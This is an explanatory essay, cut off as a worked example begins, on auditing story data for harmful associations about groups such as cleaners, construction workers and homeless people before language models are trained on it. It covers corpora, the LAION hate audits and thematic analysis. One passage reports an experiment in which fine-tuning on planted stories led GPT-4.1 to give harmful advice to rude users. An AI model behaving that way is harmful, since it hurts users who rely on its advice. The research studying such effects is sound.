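# Auditing story data for harmful associations before training at scale, and how far close reading can go

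## What do story-generating models learn from, and when is an association harmful?

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a large collection of texts mostly written by people. When those texts are stories, the model also learns from how they treat women, workers, poor people and other groups. Auditing story data means examining the stories for harmful patterns, preferably before developers train a large model on them. Some of the methods are statistical. Others come from the humanities and social sciences, chiefly close reading and thematic analysis. Close reading is the slow interpretation of a text's wording, viewpoint and omissions. In thematic analysis, readers label passages and group the labels into themes.

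After collecting a hundred short stories from online workers, Halperin and Lukin (2023) argued for the reading methods in *Envisioning Narrative Intelligence*. They granted that reading every input critically is arduous when models need vast amounts of data, but thought it crucial because problematic inputs can lead to harmful outputs and people who collect data for large-scale computing seldom read it as literature.

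### How a model learns who does what

The simplest language model only counts. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, illustrate this with the sentence "Call me Ishmael". To judge how likely it is, one takes a body of text and tallies how often "me" follows "call", as against "you" or "the" or "Polly", and then how often "Ishmael" follows "me". Each step is a fraction:

probability of "me" after "call" = occurrences of "call me" ÷ occurrences of "call"

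The same arithmetic applies to characters. In a hypothetical corpus of crime stories, "the maid" comes before a verb 1,000 times, and 200 of those verbs are "stole". For "the banker", it is 10 in 1,000. A counting model will rate "stole" as 20 times more likely after "the maid" than after "the banker", though nobody wrote a rule about maids. We can't tell from the counts whether maids steal more or crime writers just like to give servants secrets.

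Large language models replace the tally with a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. During training, software gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable next time. The network approximates the patterns in its corpus instead of storing counts, so it can handle sentences nobody has written before. It can also use a very long context, so a maid who enters in chapter one can change the probabilities of words in chapter ten.

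Predicting well over that distance requires some grasp of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that one of Anthropic's models completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a finished chatbot's behaviour their account explains, but the narrower claim about prediction is hard to dispute.

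Roland and So tested what fiction contributes to training. They trained two versions of BERT, a Google model that fills in hidden words, on two billion words each. One version had only Wikipedia; in the other, novels made up a quarter of the text. On Wikipedia articles kept out of the training, the version with novels did slightly worse overall (63% of hidden words right, against 65%), but it did better on "she", "him", "them" and other pronouns, which refer back to people already introduced. Roland and So then picked out the fifty passages, from novels neither version had seen, where adding fiction had improved prediction most. Every passage had several characters, and nearly all had at least one man and one woman, often in a crisis where one exerted power over the other. BERT is small and old by present standards, and fifty passages are weak grounds for generalising. Still, the result fits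 the theory that novels largely add knowledge of how characters behave towards each other.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and post-training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train a model in stages. They first collect and clean the data. In pretraining, the model then learns to predict text from a very large and varied corpus, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues any text but has no fixed manner of its own. In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and reward the outputs they prefer. For a chatbot, this produces a helpful assistant.

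Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, specific dataset. It is one of the tools of post-training, but anyone with access to a model can also use it separately, for instance to turn a general model into a writer of bedtime stories. The training stage matters for an audit because a story is one text among billions in pretraining, whereas a few stories can change a model's behavior in fine-tuning. *Story Imprinting* (2026) demonstrated this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 6,000 short stories about people giving and receiving advice. In 100 of these, a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after an insult. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite.

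For character traits, the evidence suggests that post-training does not erase what a model learned in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for internal patterns that correspond to four such traits in OLMo-3, an open model, and found them within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Post-training changed how strongly the traits showed but did not erase the patterns.

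### The kinds of story data

Researchers commissioned some story corpora and collected others from existing writing. VIST, short for Visual Storytelling, is a commissioned corpus of stories prompted by images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, chose five photographs from a Flickr album and wrote a story about them, mostly one sentence per picture. Halperin and Lukin object that this format pushes writers towards flat description and leaves little room for backstory or conflict. *The Steep Road to Happily Ever After* (2019) notes that VIST's creators also replaced people's names with a generic male or female marker. This removes most of what could be inferred from a name about class or ethnicity but keeps gender.

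ROCStories, also written by Mechanical Turk workers, is a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life. In *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) asked workers for realistic events, a clear beginning and ending, and nothing irrelevant. In one example story they gave workers, Bill thinks he is a great basketball player and challenges Sam, who practises hard and wins by 40 points. The researchers wanted to teach machines common sense, so they valued what they called "stereotypical" links between events, such as losing a phone and then searching for it. They were referring to typical sequences of events, not to social groups. But a writer who chooses typical events may well choose a typical nurse or a typical thief too, and nothing in the instructions discouraged this. One worker wrote 3,057 of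 the roughly 50,000 stories in the first release, so a single person's habits can noticeably affect the collection.

WritingPrompts comes from a Reddit forum where some users post a premise and others answer with a story. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) collected three years of these posts. The forum's rules require stories to have at least 30 words and no general profanity, which limits their language but not who can be cast as the villain.

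BookCorpus is the standard example of a training set made of whole books. It contains about seven thousand novels from the self-publishing site Smashwords, many of them romance or fantasy. BERT and OpenAI's first GPT model both learned from it. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) found that 2,930 of its 7,185 distinct books occur more than once, so the characters in those books appear at least twice in the training data. BookCorpus also has no information about who wrote the books.

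General web text is the largest kind of training data and the hardest to describe. *Narrative Datasets through the Lenses of NLP and HCI* (Sultana, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites the Pile, a mixture of documents from unrelated sources that is too big for anyone to document fully. Such corpora contain stories alongside news, manuals and arguments, and the stories are usually not labelled as stories.

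The newest kind is synthetic data, which a model writes for other models to learn from or for researchers to study. For *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024) had GPT-3.5 write more than 200,000 stories from the same Reddit premises that the human writers used. Synthetic stories can repeat associations from human ones, because the model that writes them learned from human stories.

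Ten years ago a researcher could build a story generator around one of the small collections and know roughly what had gone into it. Many older systems worked by planning, selecting a sequence of events to fit given criteria, rather than by imitating prose. *Text-to-Text Automatic Story Generation* (Ma, Susilo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 57 papers from 2021 to 2025 and describes how general language models have driven most of the recent progress. The data behind a machine-written story is therefore now often an entire pretraining corpus, with any special story collection being a small addition.

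### Telling an event for or against someone

Suppose a cleaner leaves work an hour early with one floor uncleaned, and her manager notices the next day. Here are two invented ways to tell it.

> Rosa slipped out an hour early and left the third floor for somebody else. In the morning Mr Hale looked at the full bins and wondered why he had ever trusted her with a key.

> The school rang to say her son had a fever, so Rosa left the third floor and ran for the last bus. In the morning Mr Hale looked at the full bins and did not ask why.

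Both versions describe the same events, and neither contains an insult. They differ in whose thoughts the reader gets, whether Rosa has a reason, and which person has let the other down. This is narrative bias, which is bias in how a story is told, through its point of view, its distribution of roles and its omissions. Halperin and Lukin locate it in what authors recognise in a scene, whose perspective they write from, and which kinds of people they cast in roles such as hero, threat or helper.

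A harmful association is a repeated link in the data between a group and a demeaning trait, role or fate. One unkind story about a cleaner who slips out early is little evidence of one, since some cleaners do this and a writer may want such a character. But if cleaners across a corpus nearly always appear as Rosa does in the first version, shirking becomes a likely continuation whenever a cleaner appears. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) makes a similar distinction between dehumanising remarks, which can hurt someone immediately, and stereotyping and erasure, whose effects show up mainly across a whole distribution of texts.

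Harmful associations in the data may lead to representational harm once a system's output reaches the world. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) start from an existing definition, under which a system causes this harm when it shows some groups in a worse light than others, demeans them or ignores their existence. They add that the output must further entrench a harmful social hierarchy, an ordering of people that gives some more status, power or opportunity than others. They also define three kinds of behaviour that do this.

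- Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike and makes some trait the mark of a genuine member. It can be flattering. A corpus in which every nurse is a selfless woman contains a stereotype, though no one in it speaks ill of nurses.
- Demeaning sets a group apart in a way that lowers it, without making the trait a condition of belonging.
- Erasure flattens real differences between people or denies that a group exists. It is hard to spot because often there is no sentence to point to, only characters who never appear or never speak.

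Even small habits of phrasing can convey a harmful association. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) gives the example of referring to women doctors in a way that implies doctors are men by default.

### Depicting prejudice and endorsing it

A story can still depict prejudice without endorsing it. Fiction needs villains and wrongs, and a novel about racism would be poor if none of its characters were racist. Suppose a landlord in a story tells his tenant that people on benefits always steal. In one plot, his missing watch turns up in his own coat after he has thrown out an innocent family. In another, it turns up under the tenant's mattress. The landlord says the same thing in both plots, but only the second endorses his prejudice.

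Corvi and colleagues distinguish an utterance's wording from its purpose, and both from its effects in the world. They apply the scheme to the outputs of AI systems, but it fits the landlord example equally well. Literary theory leads to the same distinction. Roland and So cite James Phelan's view that readers follow characters who pursue their own ends while remaining aware that an author invented them for some purpose. Someone judging the landlord story therefore has to ask whom the narration favors and what the plot confirms. Reasonable readers will sometimes disagree, especially over irony and unreliable narrators.

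It is less clear how far the distinction survives training, since a model learns to predict the bigot's lines along with everyone else's. In one *Story Imprinting* experiment, helpful characters abruptly mentioned bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters mentioned crows. The fine-tuned assistant picked up the bee habit more readily than the crow habit. If prejudice spreads in the same way, a slur from a likeable helper would do more damage than the same slur from a brute. But the researchers deliberately chose nonsense quirks, so the result may not carry over to prejudice.

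Depiction also makes it harder to audit stories by counting unpleasant traits. As Huang and colleagues note, villains are conventionally greedy, cruel or weak, so a tally of such words will flag sound fiction. It is more useful to check which groups the villains belong to across many stories, and whether characters from those groups also appear in other roles.

A data audit is a systematic examination of what a corpus contains, including patterns of this kind. Auditors can read selected texts closely, use software to count features across the whole corpus, or do both. Sultana and colleagues describe doing both as moving between "zooming in" and "zooming out".

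## Why examine the data before scaling up rather than correct the model afterwards?

Scaling up means moving to a much larger corpus, and usually to a larger model as well. A developer who suspects that a story collection contains harmful associations can examine it before taking that step, or can train the model first and correct whatever goes wrong. The case for examining the data first took shape in a few papers from around 2020 and 2021. Pieced together, it has four premises:

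1. Training data is the earliest point at which anyone can intervene.
2. A model repeats a pattern to far more people than the pattern's author ever reached.
3. Retraining a large model is expensive.
4. If nobody has inspected the data, nobody can explain a harm that appears later.

The case also assumes, without saying so, that correcting the model later works less well or takes more effort than inspecting the data early. If later correction were easy and complete, all four premises could be true and there would still be no urgent need to inspect the data before scaling up.

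### Intervening early

Jo and Gebru, in *Lessons from Archives* (2019), traced many fairness problems in machine learning to decisions about how to collect and label data. They contrasted the field's laissez-faire habits with the interventionist approach of archives, where staff decide in advance what belongs in a collection. Paullada, Raji and colleagues, in *Data and its (dis)contents* (2021), quoted a data scientist's description of the laissez-faire attitude, "if it is available to us, we ingest it." Jo and Gebru did not hold that close supervision is always best, and archivists have written at length about whose records their own institutions left out.

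When stories are commissioned, researchers can intervene before any are written. One more line in the ROCStories instructions could have discouraged writers from using typical nurses and thieves. Adding it would have taken almost no effort, whereas revising 50,000 finished stories would be a large job. With web text, researchers can first intervene when they choose which sites to collect from and which pages to drop.

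Waiting also makes problems harder to correct once a dataset is public, because copies spread. Paullada and colleagues give the example of DukeMTMC, surveillance footage of people on a university campus who had not consented to its use. It went offline in June 2019, but copies remained freely available and researchers kept publishing work that used them.

Auditing data before training is useful only if the data shapes the model. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examined this link for LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with captions. The researchers used software to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million human figures in the images, then counted how often men and women appeared alongside various terms in the captions. A simple linear formula based on those counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two well-known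 kinds of image model, CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This is a strong correlation for such a crude measure, but only experiments that add or remove data can show whether changing the counts would change the models.

### Reach, and the price of starting again

Halperin and Lukin warn that careless use of human biases in algorithms can reproduce and scale them. A forum story about a thieving cleaner has some readers at first but is rarely read later. A model that has learned to associate cleaners with theft can repeat that association in thousands of new stories, for people who never visited the forum.

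This is hard to deny, but it supports fixing the model before release, not necessarily before training. A developer who finds the fault after training but before release protects the same readers. The premise better supports early inspection if faulty text gets out before the model is fixed and ends up in the next training corpus. Crawford raises this possibility in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* when she asks which perspectives will grow stronger as AI systems begin to take in their own output.

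In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that even large corporations probably could not afford to retrain their models fully and often enough to keep up with changes in how people talk about social groups. They used the term "value-lock" for the danger that a technology preserves older, less inclusive ways of seeing people. In their example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and went back to improve articles on earlier cases. A model trained before then would have learned from less complete coverage.

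Value-lock is an awkward argument for inspecting data only once, at the start, because an audit also reflects the standards of its time. The cost premise has also weakened since 2021. Pretraining is still slow and expensive, but developers keep training new models anyway, and each run is a chance to change the data. Retraining ahead of schedule is still an extra expense. Bender and colleagues accepted that fine-tuning might work instead, but noted that it would need its own carefully chosen data. The *Story Imprinting* experiments suggest that fine-tuning is powerful enough to correct at least some kinds of behaviour.

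### Documentation debt

Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for when a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. As with a loan, skipping documentation makes things easier at the start, but the work left to do grows with the dataset. They argue that undocumented data "perpetuates harm without recourse", because nobody can study its characteristics to reduce a problem. They recommend budgeting for documentation from the beginning and collecting only as much data as that budget can cover.

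WritingPrompts, a collection of stories from Reddit, is a good example of how people can build models on data without first checking it. In *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation*, DeLucia, Mueller and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 on it to find which settings produced the best stories. They wrote in their ethics section that, to their knowledge, nobody had examined the dataset for hate speech or gender bias. They had not examined it either, explaining that their research was about style, not bias in content, and the code they released had no filter for offensive stories. They urged anyone planning to deploy such a model as a writing tool to look at the research on bias first, and added that stereotyped stories would probably be dull.

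The team paid five workers to rate each of about 1,200 machine-written stories for interest, coherence, fluency and relevance to the prompt, at a total cost of $1,440. So it had money for human readers, but spent none of it on having them examine the training data.

When DeLucia and colleagues raised a setting that steers the model away from generic phrases, the stories contained more cursing, violence and sexual jokes. They had no clear explanation, but guessed that such material is somewhat less probable than tamer content, so penalising probable text makes it more common. They had not inspected the training stories, and an inventory would have let them check how much of this material the model had seen there. The check would have been partial, since GPT-2 had already learned from a large body of web text.

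Later work suggests that documentation debt is less permanent than Bender and colleagues feared. Girrbach and colleagues documented the people in LAION-400M years after its release, using software because the task was too large for any team of readers. They could do this only because the dataset was public, since outsiders can't audit a private one. Even then, some of the data was missing. LAION distributes links rather than images, and more than 9% of the image-text pairs could no longer be recovered when the team collected its copy in September 2022.

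The fourth premise is therefore too strong. People can sometimes explain a harm by inspecting the data late. An early inspection also does not guarantee an explanation, because finding a pattern in a corpus does not prove that the pattern caused a particular output. An inspection gives people findings to check a suspected cause against.

### Does scale beat noise?

Many researchers have instead concluded that a large enough dataset can make up for its noise. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) call this the "scale beats noise" narrative in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*. They cite a paper by Jia and colleagues at Google, who held that enlarging a set of images and captions could avoid "heavy work on data curation and annotation". Birhane and colleagues criticize this position, but the reasoning behind it is reasonable. If some captions are wrong at random, the correct ones will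 outnumber them, and the model will learn the right connection between word and picture.

Something similar can happen with stories. One prolific worker wrote about 6% of the first release of ROCStories. In a corpus of 50 million stories, the same number of stories would make up 0.006%, and the worker's habits would hardly matter.

The reasoning holds for random errors and for individual quirks. It fails for errors that lean the same way. Take the invented crime corpus in which "stole" follows "the maid" in 200 cases out of 1,000. If crime writers in general have this habit, the true rate in their writing is about 20%, and the sample estimates it with a typical error of

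√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

With 100,000 cases from the same kind of writer, the sampling error falls to 0.13 points but the estimate stays at 20%, so the extra data teaches the model the prejudice more precisely.

A larger corpus can still reduce such a bias if the new text comes from different people. For example, memoirs by domestic workers would lower the 20%. Bender and colleagues doubted that web text adds this kind of variety, though the question is an empirical one. GPT-2's training data came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that 8.8–15% were women or girls. Collecting ten times as many pages in the same way would change these proportions little.

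Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, provide some direct evidence. They looked in CLIP models for the biases people show when they make snap judgements about someone's character from their face. The larger a model's training dataset, the more closely the structure of its biases resembled that of human biases. This is consistent with scale removing noise but keeping prejudice.

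### The LAION audits

Birhane and colleagues directly tested whether a larger dataset is cleaner by comparing LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, which contain about 400 million and 2.3 billion images with English captions. Both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The audit covered captions rather than stories, and it looked for hateful language, which is much easier to detect than an unfair choice of villain.

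The researchers drew 100,000 captions at random from each of the files that make up the datasets, which gave them 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. They ran every caption through Pysentimiento, a program that estimates the probability that a text is hateful, that it targets someone, and that it is aggressive. A caption failed if any of the three probabilities exceeded a threshold, normally 0.5. They called the percentage of failures the Hate Content Rate:

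Hate Content Rate = 100 × captions above the threshold ÷ captions sampled

The rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger, an increase of 46 captions in every 100,000. Birhane and colleagues reported a rise of nearly 12%, a deliberately cautious figure that compares the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset (0.304%) with the bottom for the larger one (0.341%). The central estimates differ by about 15%. The larger dataset had the higher rate at every threshold they tried, and the rates for individual files were close to each dataset's average, so a few bad files can't explain the gap.

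More than 99.6% of the captions passed in both datasets, but a failure rate of 0.344% implies some eight million failing captions in the larger dataset, against about 1.2 million in the smaller. Most of that difference comes from the datasets' sizes.

It is less certain that scale caused the rate to rise. LAION's curators used a CLIP model to score how well each caption matched its image and discarded pairs below a cut-off, which they lowered from 0.3 for LAION-400M to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the lower cut-off could explain some of the increase, and they also suspect that the larger dataset drew on lower-quality parts of the web. The change in cut-off is a serious confound for the claim that size itself makes data worse. It matters less to a developer, since lowering the cut-off is an obvious way to get more data from a finite web. The published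 files list a matching score for every pair, so someone could remove everything below 0.3 from the larger dataset and recalculate the rate.

The classifier is another weak point. In one sample caption that Birhane and colleagues print, the writer asks anybody who knows a certain man to "tell him to BURN these pants". The caption scored 0.517 for aggression, enough to fail. A slogan on a personalised T-shirt also failed, with 0.559 for targeting someone. Such mistakes need not undermine the comparison if they are equally common in both datasets. But if joke T-shirts are more common in the larger one, they account for some of the measured increase. Birhane and colleagues asked others to repeat the measurement with different classifiers.

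They then tested two models of identical design, one trained on each dataset. The test used 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Dataset, whose volunteers consented to take part, wore the same grey T-shirt and reported their own race and gender. For each face, the model picked the best match from eight descriptions: "a photo of" a human being, an animal, a gorilla, a chimpanzee, an orangutan, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person.

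| Result | Model trained on LAION-400M | Model trained on LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| All faces matched to "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black women matched to "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Black men matched to "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition | 73.9% | 75.4% |

A developer who watched only the last row would have concluded that the larger dataset was an improvement.

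These numbers are alarming, but the test behind them is fragile. Few people caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so a low score for that description is weak evidence by itself. Birhane and colleagues concede that other labels, another wording or another model design could reverse the results. A rise of 46 hateful captions per 100,000 also hardly seems enough to produce a fivefold jump in one group's scores, so the two halves of the audit may be less closely connected than their order suggests. In a follow-up on 14 models, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues found that with more data the association with crime grew stronger in larger models but weaker in some smaller ones. The audits refute the idea that scale reliably cleans up a dataset, but they don't establish that scale always makes it worse.

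Checking a small dataset can underestimate the problems in a larger one. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the audit, used the smaller dataset to predict that at most 7.1 million captions in the larger one would fail. Direct sampling of the larger dataset put the number at 7.9 million or more. A clean pilot corpus therefore does not guarantee that the corpus replacing it will be clean, and auditing has to continue as the collection grows.

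### What careful curation costs

Supporters of scale can accept all this and still object that curation is too slow. Crawford calculates that looking at every image in LAION-5B, the parent collection of LAION-2B-en, for ten seconds each would take 1,584 years. Even auditing with software is burdensome, because the LAION-2B-en images take up 6.2 terabytes. Birhane and colleagues note that assembling such a dataset takes less effort than investigating it, and that researchers with few resources usually do the investigating. If Bender and colleagues' budget rule were binding, developers who followed it would have to do without most of the text that has made recent models capable.

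Curation can also narrow the data, as some of its advocates acknowledge. The makers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web text, discarded every page that contained any of about 400 words, mostly about sex. Bender and colleagues point out that this removes pages that LGBTQ people write for one another along with pornography. A story corpus cleaned this way would lose many of the novels that treat abuse or racism seriously. Paullada and colleagues add that attempts to remove bias from models can reduce their accuracy.

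These objections apply more to crude removal than to inspection. Bender and colleagues wanted curators to choose what to put in, and to seek out underrepresented communities, rather than weed out bad pages afterwards. *Into the LAION's Den* suggests publishing each text's scores from several hate detectors and letting users set their own limits, so that someone training a model to illustrate children's stories could be stricter than someone producing stock photographs. The data would then be examined early, with users deciding what to remove once they know the model's purpose.

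Opinion in industry may also have shifted towards choosing data more carefully. Crawford quotes the claim in a leaked Google memo that "data quality scales better than data size". Quality in that sense need not include fairness to cleaners or maids, but a company that sorts its data for quality has already done part of the work of an audit.

### Which premise each side rejects

People who expect errors to cancel out at scale reject the second premise because they doubt that the model will repeat the pattern at all. Their reasoning is sound for random mistakes but weak when the errors come from shared prejudices. People who trust post-training accept that a pretrained model will have absorbed the pattern, but deny that removing it requires an expensive new pretraining run. They can also treat the fourth premise as unimportant, because a developer may be able to detect and suppress a harm without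 knowing its source.

This second position is the stronger one. Post-training clearly changes how models behave, and it can address faults in the finished system that no reader of the data would have predicted. But it has difficulty with harms nobody thought to test for. Bender and colleagues observe that auditing a model for bias requires knowing beforehand which social categories matter, and that most audits start from categories protected by American law, such as race and gender. A developer who tests only for those may never notice that the model always portrays cleaners as lazy. The OLMo-3 study of character traits also suggests that post-training may suppress harmful associations only superficially.

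Software audits of data have the same limitation. Pysentimiento, for example, detects only what its makers trained it to detect. Early inspection therefore helps here mainly when people read the data, because they can notice patterns nobody thought to look for. Paullada and colleagues report that researchers found some of the most disturbing contents of datasets by searching them by hand, but that this method does not scale.

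Whether auditing the data takes less work than correcting the model depends heavily on the size of the collection. A model trained on a pretraining corpus will need correcting later, whatever anyone does beforehand. But a fine-tuning set can be small enough to read in full. A few people could have read all 6,000 of the *Story Imprinting* stories before training began.

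## How is a close reading of a story dataset carried out?

Someone who reads thousands of training stories straight through will remember the most striking ones and forget most of the others. Critics and social scientists have methods that partly guard against this. Close reading slows readers down within a single text, and thematic analysis helps them move from single texts to patterns across a collection.

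### Reading one text closely

Close reading comes from literary criticism. In the 1920s the Cambridge critic I. A. Richards gave students poems without the poets' names and studied their written responses. French schools have long taught a similar exercise, *explication de texte*. The reader concentrates on the wording and mostly ignores the author's life. Halperin and Lukin quote a description of the method as "minute and patient reading" for ambiguities, tensions and ironies. They also list patterns to watch for, including word choice, figures of speech, symbols, tense, voice and sentence structure.

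The two invented versions of Rosa's early departure can serve as an exercise in noticing details that a reader skimming for insults would miss. In the hostile version she "slipped out", which suggests stealth, as "left" would not. She also leaves the third floor "for somebody else", which implies a victim the reader never meets. The sympathetic version has neither phrase. But in both versions the manager is "Mr Hale" and the cleaner is only "Rosa", so he has a title and a surname even in the version sympathetic to her.

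### From passages to themes

*Using thematic analysis in psychology* (Braun and Clarke, 2006), the most widely used guide to thematic analysis, starts from codes, which are short labels that a reader attaches to passages. In one example, a woman explains that she and her partner half-heartedly considered a name change, but the paperwork was "too much like hard work". Braun and Clarke give this passage two codes, "talked about with partner" and "too much hassle to change name". A theme is broader than a code and captures something important about the data in relation to the research question.

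They divide the work into six phases:

1. Read the whole dataset at least once before coding anything, and note down first ideas.
2. Go through every item with equal attention and code whatever might matter. A passage can have several codes, and the reader should keep some of the surrounding text so that the context survives.
3. Sort the codes into possible themes and gather the passages that belong to each.
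4. Check the themes, first against the gathered passages and then against the whole dataset, which means reading it again.
5. Define each theme in a sentence or two, including what it leaves out, and name it.
6. Write the analysis, with extracts that support an argument.

Readers move back and forth between the phases. The fourth phase is especially valuable for an audit because rereading everything with a theme in mind gives them the best chance of finding stories that contradict it. Braun and Clarke tell readers to keep such cases.

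The reader also has to decide where the themes will come from. An inductive reader codes whatever stands out, and so can find patterns nobody thought to look for, although Braun and Clarke warn that no one reads without assumptions. A theoretical reader starts with a question, such as how the stories treat poor people, and codes for that. Readers can also code either what a text states outright or its underlying ideas, which is where narrative bias mostly appears.

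Braun and Clarke set no minimum number of appearances for a theme. They judge a theme by whether it helps to answer the research question. They cite Clarke's study of 26 talk shows about lesbian and gay parents, in which the six key themes each appeared in between two and 22 shows.

Braun and Clarke later became stricter about what counts as a theme. In *Everything changes… well some things do*, they distinguish a theme from a topic summary, which only collects everything people said on a subject. In their example, a study of disabled people shopping for clothes, "barriers" would be a topic summary covering steps, narrow aisles and high shelves. A theme would unite the same observations around an idea, such as prejudice against disabled people in the way shops are built.

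### One hundred stories from sixty photographs

Halperin and Lukin adapted these methods to story data. They wanted to know how people invent stories from pictures, so that designers could build better story-generating systems. They say they had not expected narrative bias to be so prominent.

The dataset contains 100 stories that 73 online workers wrote about twenty sequences of three images, with five workers for each sequence. Ten sequences were Flickr photographs from VIST, showing ordinary scenes and tourist sights. The other ten came from experiments in which a person directed a small ground robot through a building as if on a search-and-rescue mission. Those pictures are dim, low in resolution and taken from an odd angle, and they show an unfinished building with some household objects and no people. Each story paid $2.50 and was expected to take ten to fifteen minutes.

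The workers saw the images one at a time. For each image they listed objects that caught their attention and described the scene factually. They began a story after the second image, continued it after the third and then gave it a title. They could not go back and change anything. Writers who improvise like this may use the first character that comes to mind, so their stories could contain more stereotypes than fiction revised over several drafts.

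The only two readers were Halperin and Lukin themselves. They treated each story, together with its object lists, scene descriptions and title, as a social scientist would treat an interview transcript. They worked in four rounds, each covering about a quarter of the stories. In each round both readers annotated the stories, noted patterns and grouped similar ones, and then each wrote a memo summarising the codes before they met to compare. After the last round they spent several hours discussing all 100 stories one by one and settled on five themes:

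- **Seeing and imagining.** Some writers captioned the pictures, some drew reasonable inferences, and some invented freely. One added a troll who wants to talk about a car's extended warranty.
- **Treatment of objects.** Writers overlooked an object, left it as scenery, or gave it a part in the story. A barely visible plant became "Diane", a valued member of a building crew.
- **Use of the senses.** Some stories describe only what a character sees, while others add smells, sounds and textures.
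- **Mood.** Writers who found a scene gloomy either made things worse, in one case with a monster that eats human flesh, or turned them round towards a happy ending.
- **Narrative bias.** Writers revealed their assumptions through recognition, viewpoint and casting.

Braun and Clarke warn against presenting the questions put to participants as though they were themes. Halperin and Lukin go well beyond their own questions, but the questions still visibly influenced their themes. They asked workers to list objects, describe a scene and then imagine a story, and three of their themes concern objects, scenery and the gap between description and imagination. They did not ask about women, workers or homeless people, so the fifth theme is the hardest to explain as a product of the questions.

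### What the readers found under narrative bias

One robot image includes a poster with Arabic writing. A writer who recognised the script described Iron Man in front of Egyptian pyramids and made "a Dubai Emirati" one of the building's main investors. Another writer noticed only an Iron Man poster and wrote about people waking up after a party. In a third story, the narrator sees some signs and admits to not understanding the language. Halperin and Lukin count all three as linguistic or cultural bias.

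That is a very broad use of the word. Not knowing Arabic limits what a writer can put in a story, but it isn't a prejudice. Thousands of similar omissions would still leave a corpus with little Arabic in it. The investor is more telling, because the writer had just mentioned Egypt, yet the Arabic apparently led the writer to bring in money from the Gulf.

Writers who saw the same pictures also chose different viewpoints. For a train, most wrote about passengers and a few about staff. For the unfinished building, most took the builders' side, and few took the view of someone without secure housing. The contrast was sharpest for a set of landscape photographs. In one story, Sioux hunters looking for buffalo watch white people marching "like zombies" towards a huge relic. In another, a president sends in jets, and a pilot looks down on the "Lewis and Clark trail", named after the explorers the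 American government sent across the continent in 1804.

Halperin and Lukin conclude that the land belongs to Indigenous people in the first of these stories and "unequivocally" to colonial explorers in the other. A president and a place name are weak support for "unequivocally". They also don't discuss the Sioux story's setting in Arizona, far from the Sioux homelands on the northern plains. A writer can take a people's side and still blur the differences between peoples, which is part of what Corvi and colleagues mean by erasure. But the story is titled *Curiosity on Mars*, so it may not have been meant to be accurate.

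The most direct evidence of harmful associations comes from which kinds of people the stories cast in which roles. In *The Lazy Workman*, a man on a building site takes off his shoes, watches television and pretends to be busy when his boss drives up. In *Mario Batali Fan Does Not like to Work*, a contractor slacks off and plans to make his client think he has been working. Halperin and Lukin add that construction workers in the United States are often immigrants, so contempt for the job can easily become contempt for a group.

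In *The New Office*, the site's manager is a woman. She is delighted with her new room, but the workers might have finished already "if she didn't keep asking when it would be done". *Tabitha's Project* is a counter-example, in which the heroine puts up drywall and renovates a building for a secret worldwide club that saves turtles. The writers who created Tabitha and the slacking contractor had seen the same three images.

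People without homes mostly appear as a danger or as a plot device in someone else's story. In *Bob's Log Stardate 9.28.21*, Bob finds somebody squatting in a building under construction and calls the owner. *A Job Not Finished* describes abandoned tools as "ripe for the picking for any wandering thief", followed by a worry that "any number of homeless people" might discover the place. The writer associates the two groups by putting them both outside the same unlocked door, though the quoted passage never calls homeless people thieves.

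### From one phrase to a theme

The following worked example shows how a reader moves from such details to a theme. It uses illustrative codes, not Halperin and Lukin's own.

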